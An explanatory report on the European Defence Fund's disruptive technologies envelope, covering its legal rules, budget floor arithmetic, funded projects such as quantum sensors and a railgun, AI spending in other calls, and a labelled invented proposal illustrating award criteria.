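# The European Defence Fund's money for disruptive technologies and its use for AI

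## What is the disruptive technologies envelope, and which special rules apply to it?

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is the European Union's grant programme for joint defence research and development for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission runs it and pays companies, research institutes and universities from different European countries to work together on military technology. By law, between 4% and 8% of the budget, called the disruptive technologies envelope, goes to technologies that could radically change how countries defend themselves. The legal definition of a disruptive technology doesn't mention AI or any other particular technology, and the EDF also funds AI from the rest of its budget, so the envelope is not the EU's budget for military AI.

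### How the fund works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) created the European Defence Fund (EDF) to make Europe's defence industry more competitive, efficient and innovative. Its preamble justifies public funding on the grounds that governments are almost the only customers for military equipment and also control its export, so companies cannot fund large research projects themselves in the hope of finding buyers later. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) also points to fragmentation, with 27 national defence markets in the EU and the biggest contractors based in only a few countries. The EDF provides an average of about €1.14 billion a year, equal to roughly 11% of all defence research and development spending in the EU. By March 2025 it had 162 projects under way, with an average of 19 participants from eight countries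 in each.

Each project is either a research action or a development action. A research action is meant to produce new knowledge, mostly through applied research, and must focus exclusively on defence uses. A development action covers designing, prototyping or testing a product, or upgrading an existing one. About a third of the budget goes to research and two thirds to development, and the Commission may move up to 20% of either amount to the other.

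A yearly work programme sets the subjects. The Commission drafts it with national experts and then needs the backing of a committee of member states' representatives. If the committee delivers no opinion, the Commission cannot adopt the programme, so governments can block it without voting it down. The work programmes divide the money into 17 categories. Fifteen are thematic, such as air combat, cyber and underwater warfare. The other two, for disruptive technologies and for small and medium-sized firms, cut across all subjects. The calls for disruptive technologies also belong to the EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), the EDF's set of measures for innovation and small firms.

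Two smaller programmes came before the European Defence Fund (EDF). The European Defence Industrial Development Programme, with €500 million, paid for development, and the Preparatory Action on Defence Research paid for research. The Preparatory Action funded 18 projects, all of which had ended by March 2025. It also ran a few small calls for disruptive technologies, so setting money aside for them began before the EDF.

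### What counts as disruptive

Under Article 2(13) of the Regulation, a technology is disruptive for defence if it causes a radical change, which can include a "paradigm shift" in how countries think about defence and carry it out. It can be entirely new or an improvement on something older. The technology may do this, for example, by replacing existing technologies or making them obsolete.

The test is therefore the technology's effect, so an improved version of an old technology qualifies if the resulting change is radical enough. For example, using well-known software methods to let one operator direct hundreds of drones could qualify. A new alloy that makes armour slightly lighter probably would not.

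Nobody can observe a technology's disruptive effect when the Commission awards the money, so the Regulation relies on potential. Article 6 covers projects that are "conducive to developing" disruptive technologies, and evaluators use the general award criteria in Article 12 to judge what the results might be. Under the first criterion, an applicant has to show excellence or a potential for disruption, in particular through significant advantages over existing defence products. Under the second, the applicant can cite ground-breaking concepts or a technology that the defence sector has not used before.

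These criteria apply to every EDF proposal, including one to upgrade an armoured vehicle. The Regulation sets no separate test or threshold for disruptiveness. In practice, a project counts as disruptive because it won funding from a call that the work programme listed under disruptive technologies. (Article 4(4), which sets the 4–8% rule, also refers to "awards of funding", so the Commission could arguably count a suitable project from another call.) The Regulation doesn't require anyone to check afterwards whether a project proved disruptive. Its performance indicators cover things like participants, projects, patents and jobs, and none of them measures whether a funded technology displaced an older one. The interim evaluation had to report the amounts allocated to disruptive technologies.

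The envelope's total therefore doesn't show how much the Fund spends on AI. It excludes AI projects funded through thematic calls, such as those on cyber defence, and could include projects unrelated to AI, such as a new kind of propellant funded through a disruptive call.

### Four to eight per cent of what?

Article 4(4) applies its percentages to the EDF's total budget for the seven years. Three different totals are in circulation.

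| Budget used as the base | Total | Floor (4%) | Ceiling (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Regulation, 2021 | €7.953 billion | €318 million | €636 million |
| Regulation as amended in 2024 | €9.453 billion | €378 million | €756 million |
| Money left after transfers | about €7.3 billion | €292 million | €584 million |

The second total includes €1.5 billion that an amendment of February 2024 added to the EDF and tied to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), an EU initiative that directs money from several programmes towards critical technologies. The third total is lower because money was moved out of the EDF. According to the European Commission's evaluation, the fund was reduced by €1.5 billion for the European Defence Industry Programme, which was still a proposal at the time, €400 million for a secure satellite network, €260 million for ammunition production and €10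 million for joint procurement. Subtracting this €2.17 billion from €9.453 billion leaves €7.283 billion, which the Commission rounds to €7.3 billion.

The largest transfer cancels out the increase, so the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) describes the extra €1.5 billion as earmarked for the new industry programme and unavailable for additional EDF projects.

Article 4(4) bases the floor on the total in the first paragraph of the same article. The transfers did not change that total, which is still €9.453 billion in the European Union's consolidated text of the Regulation, current to December 2025. Read literally, the Regulation therefore sets the floor at €378 million, or about €54 million a year. One can object that the calculation should not include money that has left the programme, in which case €292 million is enough. The difference is €86 million, more than a year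 and a half of spending at the higher floor. The choice of base matters because the EDF has stayed close to the floor. The Commission's evaluation put the disruptive share at 4.3%, measured against a third base, the budget awarded so far.

Article 4(4) applies to the period as a whole and sets no yearly quota, so a year of low funding does not breach the rule if later years make up the difference. The preamble gives no reason for either percentage.

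### Freedom from partners and from fixed fields

Article 10(4) requires an ordinary EDF project to have a consortium of at least three organisations from at least three EU member states or associated countries. Associated countries are non-EU countries that take part in the fund (Norway and, since December 2025, Ukraine). The article also requires that at least three of the partners, from at least two countries, do not control one another or share an owner.

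Article 10(5) waives all these requirements for disruptive technologies and for studies. According to the preamble, a single organisation could therefore carry out the project, and disruptive work needs flexibility because the ideas may come from people outside the traditional defence industry. A start-up with a promising sensor, for example, may not know two suitable partners abroad, and finding them takes time.

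The waiver removes a legal minimum but does not oblige the Commission to design calls for single applicants. One of the six general award criteria still rewards new cross-border cooperation, so a single firm is at a disadvantage in calls that use that criterion. Participants must still be based in the EU or an associated country, do the funded work there, and be free of control from any other country unless their government provides approved security guarantees.

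The second exception concerns subject matter. Article 24(3) confines ordinary research topics to three broad fields:

- preparation, protection, deployment and sustainability of forces;
- information, command, communications, surveillance and cyber defence;
- engagement and effectors, meaning weapons and the systems that deliver them.

The disruptive part of the work programme may go beyond these fields. The value of this freedom is hard to judge, because the fields are already so wide that few military technologies fall outside them. AI clearly fits into the second field, which is one reason the EDF can pay for it without using the envelope. The exemption applies only to the list of fields, so disruptive topics must still be consistent with the defence priorities that member states have set together.

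### The two versions of Article 6

Article 6 sets a separate procedure for the envelope, but the article's wording has changed since 2021. The 2021 version required the Commission to award money "following open and public consultations on disruptive technologies for defence". The committee of member states had to vote on each award, which took the form of a legal act. The work programme could set the form of funding, such as a grant, a prize or a purchase contract, but Article 6 provided no special flexibility on the criteria or the selection procedure.

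Parliament and Council replaced this text with *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653*, in force since 23 December 2025. The new Article 6 drops the public consultation and no longer mentions a vote on each award. Instead, the work programme sets how the EDF funds disruptive projects, which criteria they must meet, what procedure leads to an award, and how the funding is carried out. The Commission can therefore write simpler rules for these calls alone, with fewer criteria and a shorter award procedure, provided that the committee approves the work programme containing them.

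The amendment was meant to speed up funding. In the normal EDF cycle, the Commission publishes calls in one year, selects projects in the next and signs the grants by the end of that year. A team that applied in 2024 could wait until late 2025 for a signature, which is a long time for a small firm in a fast-moving field. The European Commission (2025) proposed the amendment in April 2025, arguing that disruptive projects can be small and may need quick support. Parliament and Council kept the article almost word for word but strengthened the reasons in the preamble, which now calls for "significantly" shorter procedures and adds that the change must not undermine the principle of excellence. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes limited and targeted.

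It is unclear whether a work programme can exempt disruptive calls from the committee vote that Article 11(2) requires for EDF awards in general. The amendment did not change Article 11(2), and the new Article 6 contains no express exemption from it. The natural reading is still that a work programme may now set a different procedure for these calls, since procedures are among the things it lays down and the preamble refers to shortening the way the EU decides on support. If that reading is right, member states have given up some control over individual projects but kept control over the rules of the competition.

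The Commission used the new power within weeks, amending the 2026 work programme in February 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU amends defence funding processes, sets stage for Ukraine’s involvement* reported that the Commission had halved the length of applications for disruptive calls and reduced the number of award criteria.

On 9 October 2026 the Council, where member states' governments sit, gave final approval to a wider package of defence laws that amends the EDF again. The compromise text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describes the general award criteria as overly complex, unclear and hard to apply, and allows every EDF call to use a selection of them. It also permits multi-year work programmes. Ordinary calls will then have part of the flexibility that disruptive calls gained ten months earlier.

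### Who pays for a prototype

Disruptive projects get no special financial treatment. Under Article 13, the share of eligible costs that the EDF may cover depends on the activity. It can cover up to 100% for research, studies and design, up to 20% for a prototype that can demonstrate its performance in an operational environment, and up to 80% for testing, qualification and certification.

The EU deliberately pays a smaller share for prototypes than for the stages before and after. Before the prototype, companies have no market from which to recover their costs, so the EU may pay for everything. At the prototype stage, governments usually decide whether to invest in a product and begin to acquire it, and according to the preamble, their commitment is credible only if they pay most of the cost. Article 21 also requires the consortium in a development action, from the prototype onwards, to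 present documents from national authorities showing that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology. Neither article makes an exception for disruptive technologies. A single start-up can thus receive full funding for its research without a foreign partner or a government customer, but to get EDF money for a prototype, it will need at least two interested governments and someone to cover most of the cost.

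Bonuses can raise the EDF's share of costs above the basic 20% limit for development actions. For a prototype with €10 million in eligible costs, the basic contribution is €2 million. The rate rises by 10 percentage points if the work belongs to a project under Permanent Structured Cooperation, a framework in which member states run joint military projects. It rises by 20 points if small firms from countries other than those of the larger partners do 10% of the work, because the bonus is twice their share. It rises by another 10 points if mid-sized companies, with up to 3,000 staff, do at least 15%. These bonuses add up to 40 points, but the Regulation caps the total at 35, so the EDF would pay 55%, or €5.5 million. This example uses the rules before the October 2026 package, which raises the bonus for small firms, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light to laws boosting EU defence industry*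 (2026).

The December 2025 amendment also lets member states get around the limit by transferring some of their EU regional funding to the EDF. That money can cover up to 100% of the cost of a prototype and its testing. The Commission must spend it for the benefit of the country that transferred it.

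## What has the money been spent on, and how much of it went to AI?

The disruptive technologies envelope has mostly paid for research on sensors, quantum technology, lasers, new materials and an electromagnetic gun, and few of its projects have any visible link to AI. The EDF budgeted €226.1 million for the envelope from 2021 to 2025. Most of the EDF's AI work falls under other calls, and by a rough count that work received about as much money as the whole envelope.

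### Six years of disruptive calls

Every work programme so far has set at least one disruptive subject and also let applicants propose their own. The planned budgets in the table come from the European Commission's *European Defence Fund (EDF) Calls 2021* (2021), *European Defence Fund Info Days 2022* (2022), *EDF Calls for Proposals 2024* and *EDF Calls for Proposals 2026*, and from its factsheet for 2025.

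| Year | Subjects | Planned budget | Known projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Quantum sensing; over-the-horizon radar; non-line-of-sight optical sensors; additive manufacturing (3D printing); open call | €60 million, plus €10 million for the open call | ADEQUADE, ENLIGHTEN, iFURTHER, ROLIAC |
| 2022 | Adaptive camouflage; electromagnetic artillery; open topic | €40 million | ACROSS, DISCMAM, SILENT, THEMA |
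| 2023 | Laser weapons; open topic | €33–43 million (estimate) | TALOS-TWO |
| 2024 | Quantum technologies; open topic | €40 million | ORQESTRA, Q-ARM, SQORPION (quantum); ABBOT, HARVEST, INNOSWAMP, METASTEALTH, NEUROQUAD, Silfrared (open) |
| 2025 | Great-depth technologies, for the deep sea; open topic | €43 million | Results announced in April 2026 without a list of disruptive winners |
| 2026 | Over-the-horizon sensing; open topic | €57 million | Selection normally follows in 2027 |

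Subtracting the other four years from the €226.1 million leaves €33 million for 2023 if the total includes the 2021 open call, or €43 million if the Commission counted that call elsewhere. The higher figure looks more likely, because European Interest's *€1 billion EU funding in 54 ambitious defence industrial investments* put the disruptive share of the 2023 round at 4%, or about €41 million of the €1.03 billion awarded.

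When the EDF started, the European Commission (2021) announced a much larger figure of more than €120 million for innovation in the first year, but that sum also covered the calls for small firms.

Two subjects have returned in later calls: quantum technology in 2024, three years after its first call, and over-the-horizon sensing in 2026. The European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025) class the new sensing topic as a development action, whereas all calls for disruptive technologies in the previous five years were for research. The Commission evidently thinks this sensing technology is ready to move closer to a product.

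### Radar, atoms and a railgun

iFURTHER, one of the first four projects, dealt with over-the-horizon radar. An ordinary radar cannot detect a ship or a low-flying aircraft beyond the horizon, because its signal travels in a nearly straight line while the Earth's surface curves away. Radio waves between about 3 and 30 megahertz can reach beyond the horizon by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and coming down hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. The ionosphere changes with the time of day and the activity of the sun, so a frequency that works at noon may fail at night. According to the European Commission's *iFURTHER* (2022), the project develops technology for a network of these sensors to detect aircraft and ships. Several stations in a network can observe the same target along different signal paths, so one may get a clear signal when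 another does not.

ADEQUADE, also from 2021, is a quantum project. Quantum sensors rely on the regular ways atoms respond to motion, gravity and magnetic fields. One common design measures acceleration with a cloud of atoms that lasers have cooled almost to absolute zero. Laser pulses split each atom's quantum wave into two paths, then recombine them. If the vehicle has accelerated in the meantime, the two parts of the wave return out of step, and the size of the shift gives the acceleration. A submarine, or an aircraft with jammed satellite navigation, could use such a sensor to work out its position from its own movements.

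Rudzite Stejskala (2023) counted four quantum projects among the 122 that the EDF and its precursors had funded by early 2023. Quantum technology had a much bigger place in the 2024 call, where three projects won €23.0 million, about half of that year's €45.6 million in disruptive grants, according to the amounts in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision establishing the list of proposals selected for funding* (2025). The EDF also funds quantum technology from outside the disruptive technologies budget. Its 2026 programme has €14 million for quantum-secured military networks in the cyber category.

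The railgun is older than the EDF. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research funded a project called PILUM, and the EDF picked up the work through THEMA, which won money under the 2022 topic on electromagnetic artillery. A railgun has two parallel metal rails with a conducting piece, the armature, between them. A power supply sends a very large current up one rail, across the armature and back down the other. The current creates a magnetic field between the rails, and this field pushes the armature and the projectile forward with a force of

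F = ½ L′ I²

where L′ is the inductance of the rails per metre and I is the current. With an inductance of 0.5 microhenries per metre and a current of 2 million amperes, the force is 1 million newtons, roughly the weight of 100 tonnes. Doubling the current would quadruple it. But such currents also damage the rails, and the power supply has to deliver its energy within a few thousandths of a second.

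The 2022 topic does not depend on AI. It offered up to €15 million to bring a medium-calibre gun, its power supply and its projectile closer to use. The European Commission's *Electromagnetic artillery demonstrator* (2022) describes the attraction as long-range precision strikes, air defence and attacks on ships, using guided projectiles that leave the barrel at more than five times the speed of sound.

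### Has the EDF met its 4% floor?

The European Commission says that 4.22% of the €5.36 billion in the 2021–2025 work programmes, or about €226 million, was for disruptive technologies. The 2026 programme adds €57 million, which *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (European Commission, 2025) rounds up to almost €60 million. This brings the total to about €283 million. The amount needed in 2027 to meet the 4% minimum depends on which of the three budget totals is used.

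| Budget used as the base | Floor for 2021–2027 | Still needed in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Regulation, €7.953 billion | €318 million | €35 million |
| Regulation as amended, €9.453 billion | €378 million | €95 million |
| After transfers, about €7.3 billion | €292 million | €9 million |

If the EDF allocated another €40 million to disruptive technologies in 2027, as it did in 2022 and 2024, it would satisfy the rule on the first and third bases but fall about €55 million short of the €378 million that a literal reading of the Regulation requires. Reaching €378 million would take about €95 million in 2027, the largest annual budget for disruptive technologies so far and more than a tenth of the roughly €0.9 billion left for that year after the transfers and the first six work programmes.

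The gap could end up somewhat smaller, because the rule counts awards, which can exceed the planned budget. The 2024 call had a budget of €40 million but led to grants of €45.6 million. The Commission may also be able to count more calls. The open call of 2021 would add €10 million if the total leaves it out. The research call for small firms in the amended 2026 programme might also count, because its code contains "DIS", the letters that mark the disruptive calls, although the budget factsheet lists it separately.

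A mistake in the Commission's evaluation makes the average disruptive project look much larger than it is. The evaluation attributes more than €226 million "so far" to 13 projects, but that sum is the total of five yearly budgets, and the project data stop at the 2023 calls. When the evaluation came out in June 2025, the Commission had not yet chosen the 2024 winners, and the 2025 results followed on 15 April 2026 (Fiott, 2026). Without the 2024 and 2025 budgets, about €143 million remains, or €11 million per project instead of €17 million. The evaluation also gives a figure of €186 million that includes the 2024 programme, which leads to nearly the same result.

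### Looking for AI inside the envelope

The evaluation lists the 13 projects' fields as quantum, sensing, drones, environment, lasers, hypersonic velocity, new materials and additive manufacturing. AI is not on the list. The drone work may well include autonomy, and iFURTHER's full title refers to a "cognitive network". In radar, "cognitive" usually means that a system adjusts its transmissions to what it detects, which it may do with machine learning or with fixed rules.

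Of the nine winners in 2024, NEUROQUAD is the most likely to be an AI project. Its coordinator, Multiverse Computing, sells software that borrows methods from quantum physics, including tools for compressing AI models. The project's grant is €3.9 million, under 9% of that year's money for disruptive technologies. The names of the other eight either suggest different subjects (METASTEALTH and Silfrared, for instance, sound like stealth materials and infrared technology) or don't indicate a subject.

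A project's name is weak evidence of whether it involves AI. Sensor projects often use machine learning to pick out a faint signal from noise, so some AI work is probably part of projects whose titles don't mention it. But no call for disruptive technologies has so far specified AI as its topic. Think tanks that the Commission consulted for the evaluation asked for more investment in disruptive technologies such as AI and autonomous systems.

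### Where the AI money is

Digital transformation, an ordinary thematic category, received €203.7 million in 2021–2025, slightly less than disruptive technologies. In 2021 this included €18.5 million for "frugal learning", or training AI systems to adapt quickly from little data. Armed forces need this because they may have only a few images of a new enemy vehicle. In 2022 the category paid for shared image databases and tests of recognition systems. The European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2023* added energy-efficient computer hardware for AI. An earlier EU programme, the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, had supported AI4DEF, a project on military uses of AI.

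The category's total is a poor measure of AI spending, though. It includes €40 million for a military cloud in 2021 and €15 million in 2024 for modelling how weapons affect structures. Taking out both leaves about €149 million for topics that are plainly about AI. Other categories also include AI topics, with €13.5 million for AI in cyber defence in 2021 and €51.6 million in 2024 for two competitions, on drone navigation and satellite image analysis. Adding these gives about €214 million, or 4% of the first five work programmes. This figure is rough because it mixes planned budgets with grants and omits AI that is part of a larger system.

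That last omission is probably large. In 2024 the EDF awarded €44.9 million to AI-WASP, which develops a multifunction AI-based antenna system, and €50.0 million to iMUGS2, for unmanned ground vehicles. Each grant is close to or above that year's total for disruptive technologies. The award list doesn't make clear how much of each grant pays for AI and how much for hardware such as antennas, wheels and engines.

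Ordinary calls can also include AI, as an example from medicine shows. The European Commission's *2025 call topics description* (2025) offers €10 million for unmanned vehicles that find, sort and evacuate wounded soldiers. Applicants must study whether AI could carry out START, a method that lets a medic identify the most seriously injured in 30 seconds or less from breathing, circulation and mental state. The Commission notes the lack of large databases for training such a system and asks applicants to plan for alternatives. It also recommends that they consider who is responsible for an automated decision and how the system can explain its assessments. The project counts towards medical support, although a machine that decides whom to rescue first might radically change battlefield medicine.

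The 2026 programme continues this pattern. It allocates €70 million to digital transformation, for an AI competition and cloud services, and €16 million under the simulation category to an AI framework for military decision-making and training.

### How a technological challenge measures AI

The AI competitions are technological challenges, in which several funded teams tackle the same problem and a separate organiser tests their systems. The Commission modelled this format on autonomous systems competitions held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Like the disruptive calls, challenges belong to EUDIS, but their money comes from thematic categories and doesn't count towards the envelope.

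The 2022 challenge, on finding landmines and improvised explosive devices with ground robots and drones, shows how the format works:

1. The Commission publishes the problem with a preliminary evaluation plan, so applicants know roughly how the organiser will test them.
2. It funds one organiser and several competing teams. In 2022 it set aside €5 million for the organiser and €20 million for the teams, with a maximum of €5 million each.
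3. The organiser prepares the test sites, collects data and sets the tasks.
4. The teams build their systems and run them on the same tests, some online with recorded data and others in the field.
5. The organiser compares the results with the correct answers and goes through them with the teams, which improve their systems before the next round. The plan for 2022 had repeated rounds over four years.

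The European Commission's *Result of the EDF 2022 Calls for Proposals* (2023) names five challenge projects: AIDEDex, CONVOY, DeterMine, HiTDOC and TICHE. That number matches the budget, which provided for one organiser and four teams.

A mine detector should be judged on both how many devices it finds and how many false alarms it raises. If a test lane contains 50 buried devices, one system might find 45 of them but also raise 90 false alarms. It has found 90% of the devices, but two thirds of its alarms are wrong, and soldiers would have to stop and investigate each one. A more cautious system might raise only five false alarms but miss 15 devices. Common tests make this trade-off visible, whereas separate projects could each report only their better result. The results hold only for the soils, weather and devices tested, which is a good reason to repeat the tests in the field.

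The 2023 challenge moved to human language technology, which includes transcribing and translating speech. The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words actually spoken. If a system mishears one word and drops another in a ten-word order, its error rate is 20%. Every word counts equally, so dropping "not" raises the error rate no more than dropping "the", even though it could reverse an order. A military test therefore needs to check meaning as well.

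There were two challenges in 2024. The organiser of the satellite image challenge received €10.0 million of €24.9 million, a much bigger share than in 2022. Such tests need large sets of images in which people have already marked the right answers, and these are expensive to produce.

The 2025 challenge concerns private dialogue between people and AI systems. Welcomeurope's guide to the call, *European Defence Fund*, lists a budget of €27 million, including €7 million for the organiser, and an initial project length of 24 months. The European Commission's *EDF 2025 Call Results* reports that close to €27 million went to this challenge. Dialogue is harder to score than mine detection because a question can have many good answers. An organiser could give users tasks and count how many they complete with the system's help. Privacy needs a separate test, since a helpful system can still reveal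 something a soldier told it in confidence.

The subject for 2026 is tactical awareness, using swarms of small robots and drones that build a picture of their surroundings with AI. Each machine captures only part of the scene, and two drones may report the same vehicle from different angles, so the system has to recognise that it is one vehicle and place it correctly on a shared map. An organiser could measure how many objects the swarm finds, how accurately it locates them and how long it takes to build the map. The organiser could then switch off some of the drones to see how quickly the results get worse.

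## How do the open calls for higher-risk ideas work, and how are proposals checked?

Each year the EDF runs a non-thematic disruptive call, in which applicants choose their own subject. In 2026 it offered €27 million, in grants of up to €3 million, to teams of at least two organisations from two countries. Experts score the proposals on three criteria, and the Commission also checks the proposals' ethics. Teams that applied by the 29 September 2026 deadline will probably wait until late 2027 or early 2028 for a signed grant.

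### What a proposal must contain

The European Commission's 2026 call is open to work in any area of defence and lists AI first among its examples. Applicants must show that their technology challenges current thinking and would have a disruptive effect in a realistic military operation. They must also produce a technology, so a project that ends with a study doesn't qualify.

The technology should be at technology readiness level (TRL) 4 or above. The scale runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in use, and level 4 means that the technology works in a laboratory. It isn't entirely clear whether a project must start at level 4 or only reach it. The wording is "from TRL 4 and above" in the call text, but "reaching at least TRL4" in a copy of the EU funding portal's entry, *Non-thematic actions targeting disruptive technologies for defence*. Starting at level 4 fits better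 with the required tasks, which build on existing designs at level 4 or 5.

Each project must generate new knowledge or integrate knowledge from several fields, and it must also design a product or make existing products more efficient. A team that chooses to generate knowledge has to collect and interpret information from the battlefield or from exercise areas, which is difficult for a start-up without contacts in an army. Ukrainian organisations, which could apply for the first time in 2026, would be obvious partners for this task.

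The call requires two organisations from two EU or associated countries, although the Regulation would allow single applicants. Neither organisation may control the other, and they may not have the same owner. A start-up therefore has to find one foreign partner instead of the usual two.

According to the scheme's website, EUDIS, the grant covers 100% of the costs, but the website's explanation refers to research actions, and the 2026 call also covers other work. The grant is a lump sum. According to the European Commission's evaluation, the Commission sets the amount from a detailed budget before signing and pays it as the team completes each work package, without auditing actual spending afterwards. This spares small firms a lot of bookkeeping, but they need to define their work packages carefully because payment depends on completing them.

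### An invented AI proposal and the three criteria

Suppose a start-up in Estonia and a university in Portugal apply with a project called EARSHOT. (The project, its figures and its scores are invented.) They want to scatter cheap microphones along a front line and use AI to recognise drones by their sound. When one sensor learns the sound of a new drone, it passes an update to the others without sending recordings to a central server. The team asks for €2.8 million over 20 months, within the limit of €3 million and the normal duration of 12 to 24 months.

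Experts judge EARSHOT on three of the six general award criteria in Article 12 of the Regulation.

Under the criterion "excellence or potential for disruption", EARSHOT has to be significantly better than the radar and acoustic sensors armies already have, so it isn't enough to write that AI improves detection. A stronger case would describe a brigade that loses its radar to enemy fire and show that the microphones can still warn of low-flying drones, at a small fraction of the price of radar.

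EARSHOT's stronger claim to innovation is the way its sensors learn from one another, provided that no other defence project already does this. Its sound recognition might come from wildlife monitoring, but it would hardly be new to defence, because acoustic drone detection already exists.

**Quality and efficiency of the work.** Applicants should state their technical goals and how they will measure them. EARSHOT's goal is to detect 90% of drones at 800 metres, with at most one false alarm per sensor per day. At that rate, a network of 200 sensors could produce 200 false alarms a day, and soldiers would soon ignore them. An expert who noticed this would expect the team to set a limit for the whole network, for instance by requiring two sensors to detect the same drone before an alarm goes out.

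The call text gives no weights for the criteria and leaves the scoring and pass marks to a separate call document. It allows the Commission to evaluate in stages and to require a passing score on each criterion before a proposal moves on. Such a rule can matter more than the weights. If EARSHOT scored 5 out of 5 on two criteria and 2 on its work plan, its simple average would be 4, but it would fail if every criterion had a pass mark of 3. Applicants submit everything at once whether or not the evaluation is staged, so the stages save time only for the evaluators.

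The experts have some latitude in deciding what is disruptive. The winners in 2024 included NEUROQUAD, which uses AI and quantum technology to monitor pilots' mental state. Projects on water supply for troops in the field, a less obvious fit, won in both 2023 and 2024.

### What changed in February 2026

Before the reform, stakeholders consulted for the European Commission's evaluation called the EDF's award criteria complex and slow to assess, and recommended merging some. The Commission amended the 2026 programme on 4 February, once the new Article 6 allowed it. It halved applications for disruptive calls, dropped three criteria and, as The Brussels Times reported, streamlined the evaluation of proposals.

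The award criteria no longer include competitiveness, the autonomy of Europe's defence industry, or new cross-border cooperation. Dropping the cooperation criterion probably helps small teams most. Competitiveness and strategic dependencies are still among the call's expected impacts, but experts no longer score them separately.

The same amendment widened the choice of subjects. An earlier EUDIS description limited the call to the three original fields of the EU's STEP initiative (digital and deep technology, clean technology, and biotechnology). STEP has since gained a fourth field, defence technologies, so the limit now has little effect. AI was eligible under both versions.

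The Commission also seems to have extended the simpler rules to small firms. An early list of calls on the event platform b2match shows the small-firm research call without "DIS", the code for disruptive technologies. *Non-thematic research actions by SMEs and research organisations* describes a later version of the call, which has the code and requires applicants to demonstrate a "disruptive impact". The code would let the Commission use the shorter procedure for this call too.

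Separately from the simplification, the call itself moved away from early research between 2025 and 2026.

| | 2025 call | 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €20 million | €27 million |
| Largest grant | €4 million | €3 million |
| Normal duration | Not specified | 12 to 24 months |
| Type of project | Research action | Any action on disruptive technologies, within the activities below |
| Minimum maturity | Not specified | TRL 4 |
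| Required work | Generating knowledge | Generating or integrating knowledge, plus design or increasing efficiency |
| Not eligible | Prototypes, testing, qualification, certification, increasing efficiency | Prototypes, testing, qualification, certification |

The 2025 call was for "high-risk/high-impact research" and the foundations of radically new technologies. It excluded progress along a well-established path, even if the work was risky, and teams were asked to plan alternative directions in case their first idea failed. The 2026 text contains none of this and emphasises "a rapid time-to-market". EARSHOT, which improves a known kind of sensor, fits the 2026 call well but might have had difficulty winning funding in 2025. A university group with a new theory of machine learning and no working system would have had a better chance under the 2025 call.

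The new call is meant to produce products quickly but still doesn't fund prototypes. EARSHOT may build a few sensors and try them on a training range, because design work can include partial tests to reduce risk. For a full prototype, the team would need either a development grant, under which the EU pays a much smaller share of the costs, or another source of money.

### From the deadline to a signature

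The call opened in April 2026 and closed on 29 September. Commission staff then check whether each proposal is admissible and eligible. In 2023, 10% of proposals across the EDF failed this check, down from 15% in 2021. Independent experts score the rest. They need a security clearance, and they cannot assess a proposal if they share the coordinator's nationality or work for one of the applicants. The Commission used 223 experts for the 2021–2023 calls, and it has had trouble finding enough from smaller countries. The committee of member states then gives its opinion, and the Commission and the winners prepare the grants.

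Figures in the European Commission's evaluation show that faster scoring has not led to faster grants.

| Year of call | Deadline to results | Results to signature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 223 days | 147 days | 370 days |
| 2022 | 211 days | 175 days | 386 days |
| 2023 | 176 days | 213 days | 389 days |

The Commission cut evaluation time by 47 days between 2021 and 2023, but the next stage became 66 days longer. This is partly because it postponed some checks, such as who owns each company, until after selection, so that it only has to make them for winners. Each project also needs a security framework, and development projects have to arrange national co-financing.

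The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026) gives March 2027 as the latest date for results. If grant preparation takes as long as it did for the 2023 calls, winners will sign around the end of October 2027, 13 months after the deadline. The European Defence Agency, an EU body that supports military cooperation, manages this call for the Commission. When the evaluation came out, grants managed this way were taking three to six months longer than others. A new framework agreement is supposed to remove that delay. If it doesn't, EARSHOT might start in spring 2028, and the team would probably want to replace the AI model it chose when it applied.

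The February reform dealt mainly with application and evaluation, so it may not shorten the stage that has been getting slower. But disruptive projects with full EU funding don't have to wait for governments to sign co-financing agreements. AGILE, a planned programme for single small firms, aims for four months from application to project start, according to Austria's research funding agency FFG (2026).

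### How many proposals win

On average, 32% of proposals succeeded in the period covered by the European Commission's evaluation, and the calls for small firms and disruptive technologies were the hardest to win. The success rate has fallen since then. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.9.2025 establishing the list of proposals* (2025) lists 60 winners from 295 proposals in the 2024 round, or 20%. *Record response to European Defence Fund 2025 call* (2025), also from the Commission, reports 410 proposals in 2025 for a budget of €1.065 billion. The Commission selected 57 of them, or 14%. The 2026 calls drew a record 612 proposals for €1.006 billion. If the EDF again funds 57 projects, about 9% will succeed.

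More than half of the 2026 proposals went to the two calls for small firms. EUDIS's *SME Calls* lists 279 proposals for the research call and 54 for the development call, 333 in all. Between 16 and 19 small-firm projects won funding each year from 2023 to 2025. If a similar number win in 2026, about one proposal in 20 will be funded.

The success rate for the disruptive calls is harder to establish because the 2024 award decision lists nine winners and four reserve proposals, but not how many teams applied. The reserve proposals, which included ones from the defence company Thales and Eindhoven University of Technology, met all the criteria and missed out only because the money had run out. The budget therefore covered nine of the 13 proposals known to have met the criteria, or 69%. The success rate among all applicants must be lower unless no proposals failed earlier.

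The lower maximum grant should help fund a few more projects in 2026. Five of the six non-thematic winners in 2024 received more than €3.9 million, which suggests that applicants ask for nearly as much as they can. At €3 million each, the 2026 budget would pay for nine projects, whereas the €20 million of 2025 would have paid for five at that year's maximum. But the Commission's evaluation pointed out that small projects cost more to manage relative to their size.

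Shorter applications may also have increased competition. The number of EDF proposals rose by 49% in 2026, after the simplification, but it had already risen by 38% the year before, so the new forms can't be the only cause. More competition could cancel out part of the savings from shorter applications. For example, if an application used to cost a firm €20,000 and one in seven won, firms spent €140,000 for every grant awarded. If the cost and the success rate both halved, they would still spend €140,000 per grant.

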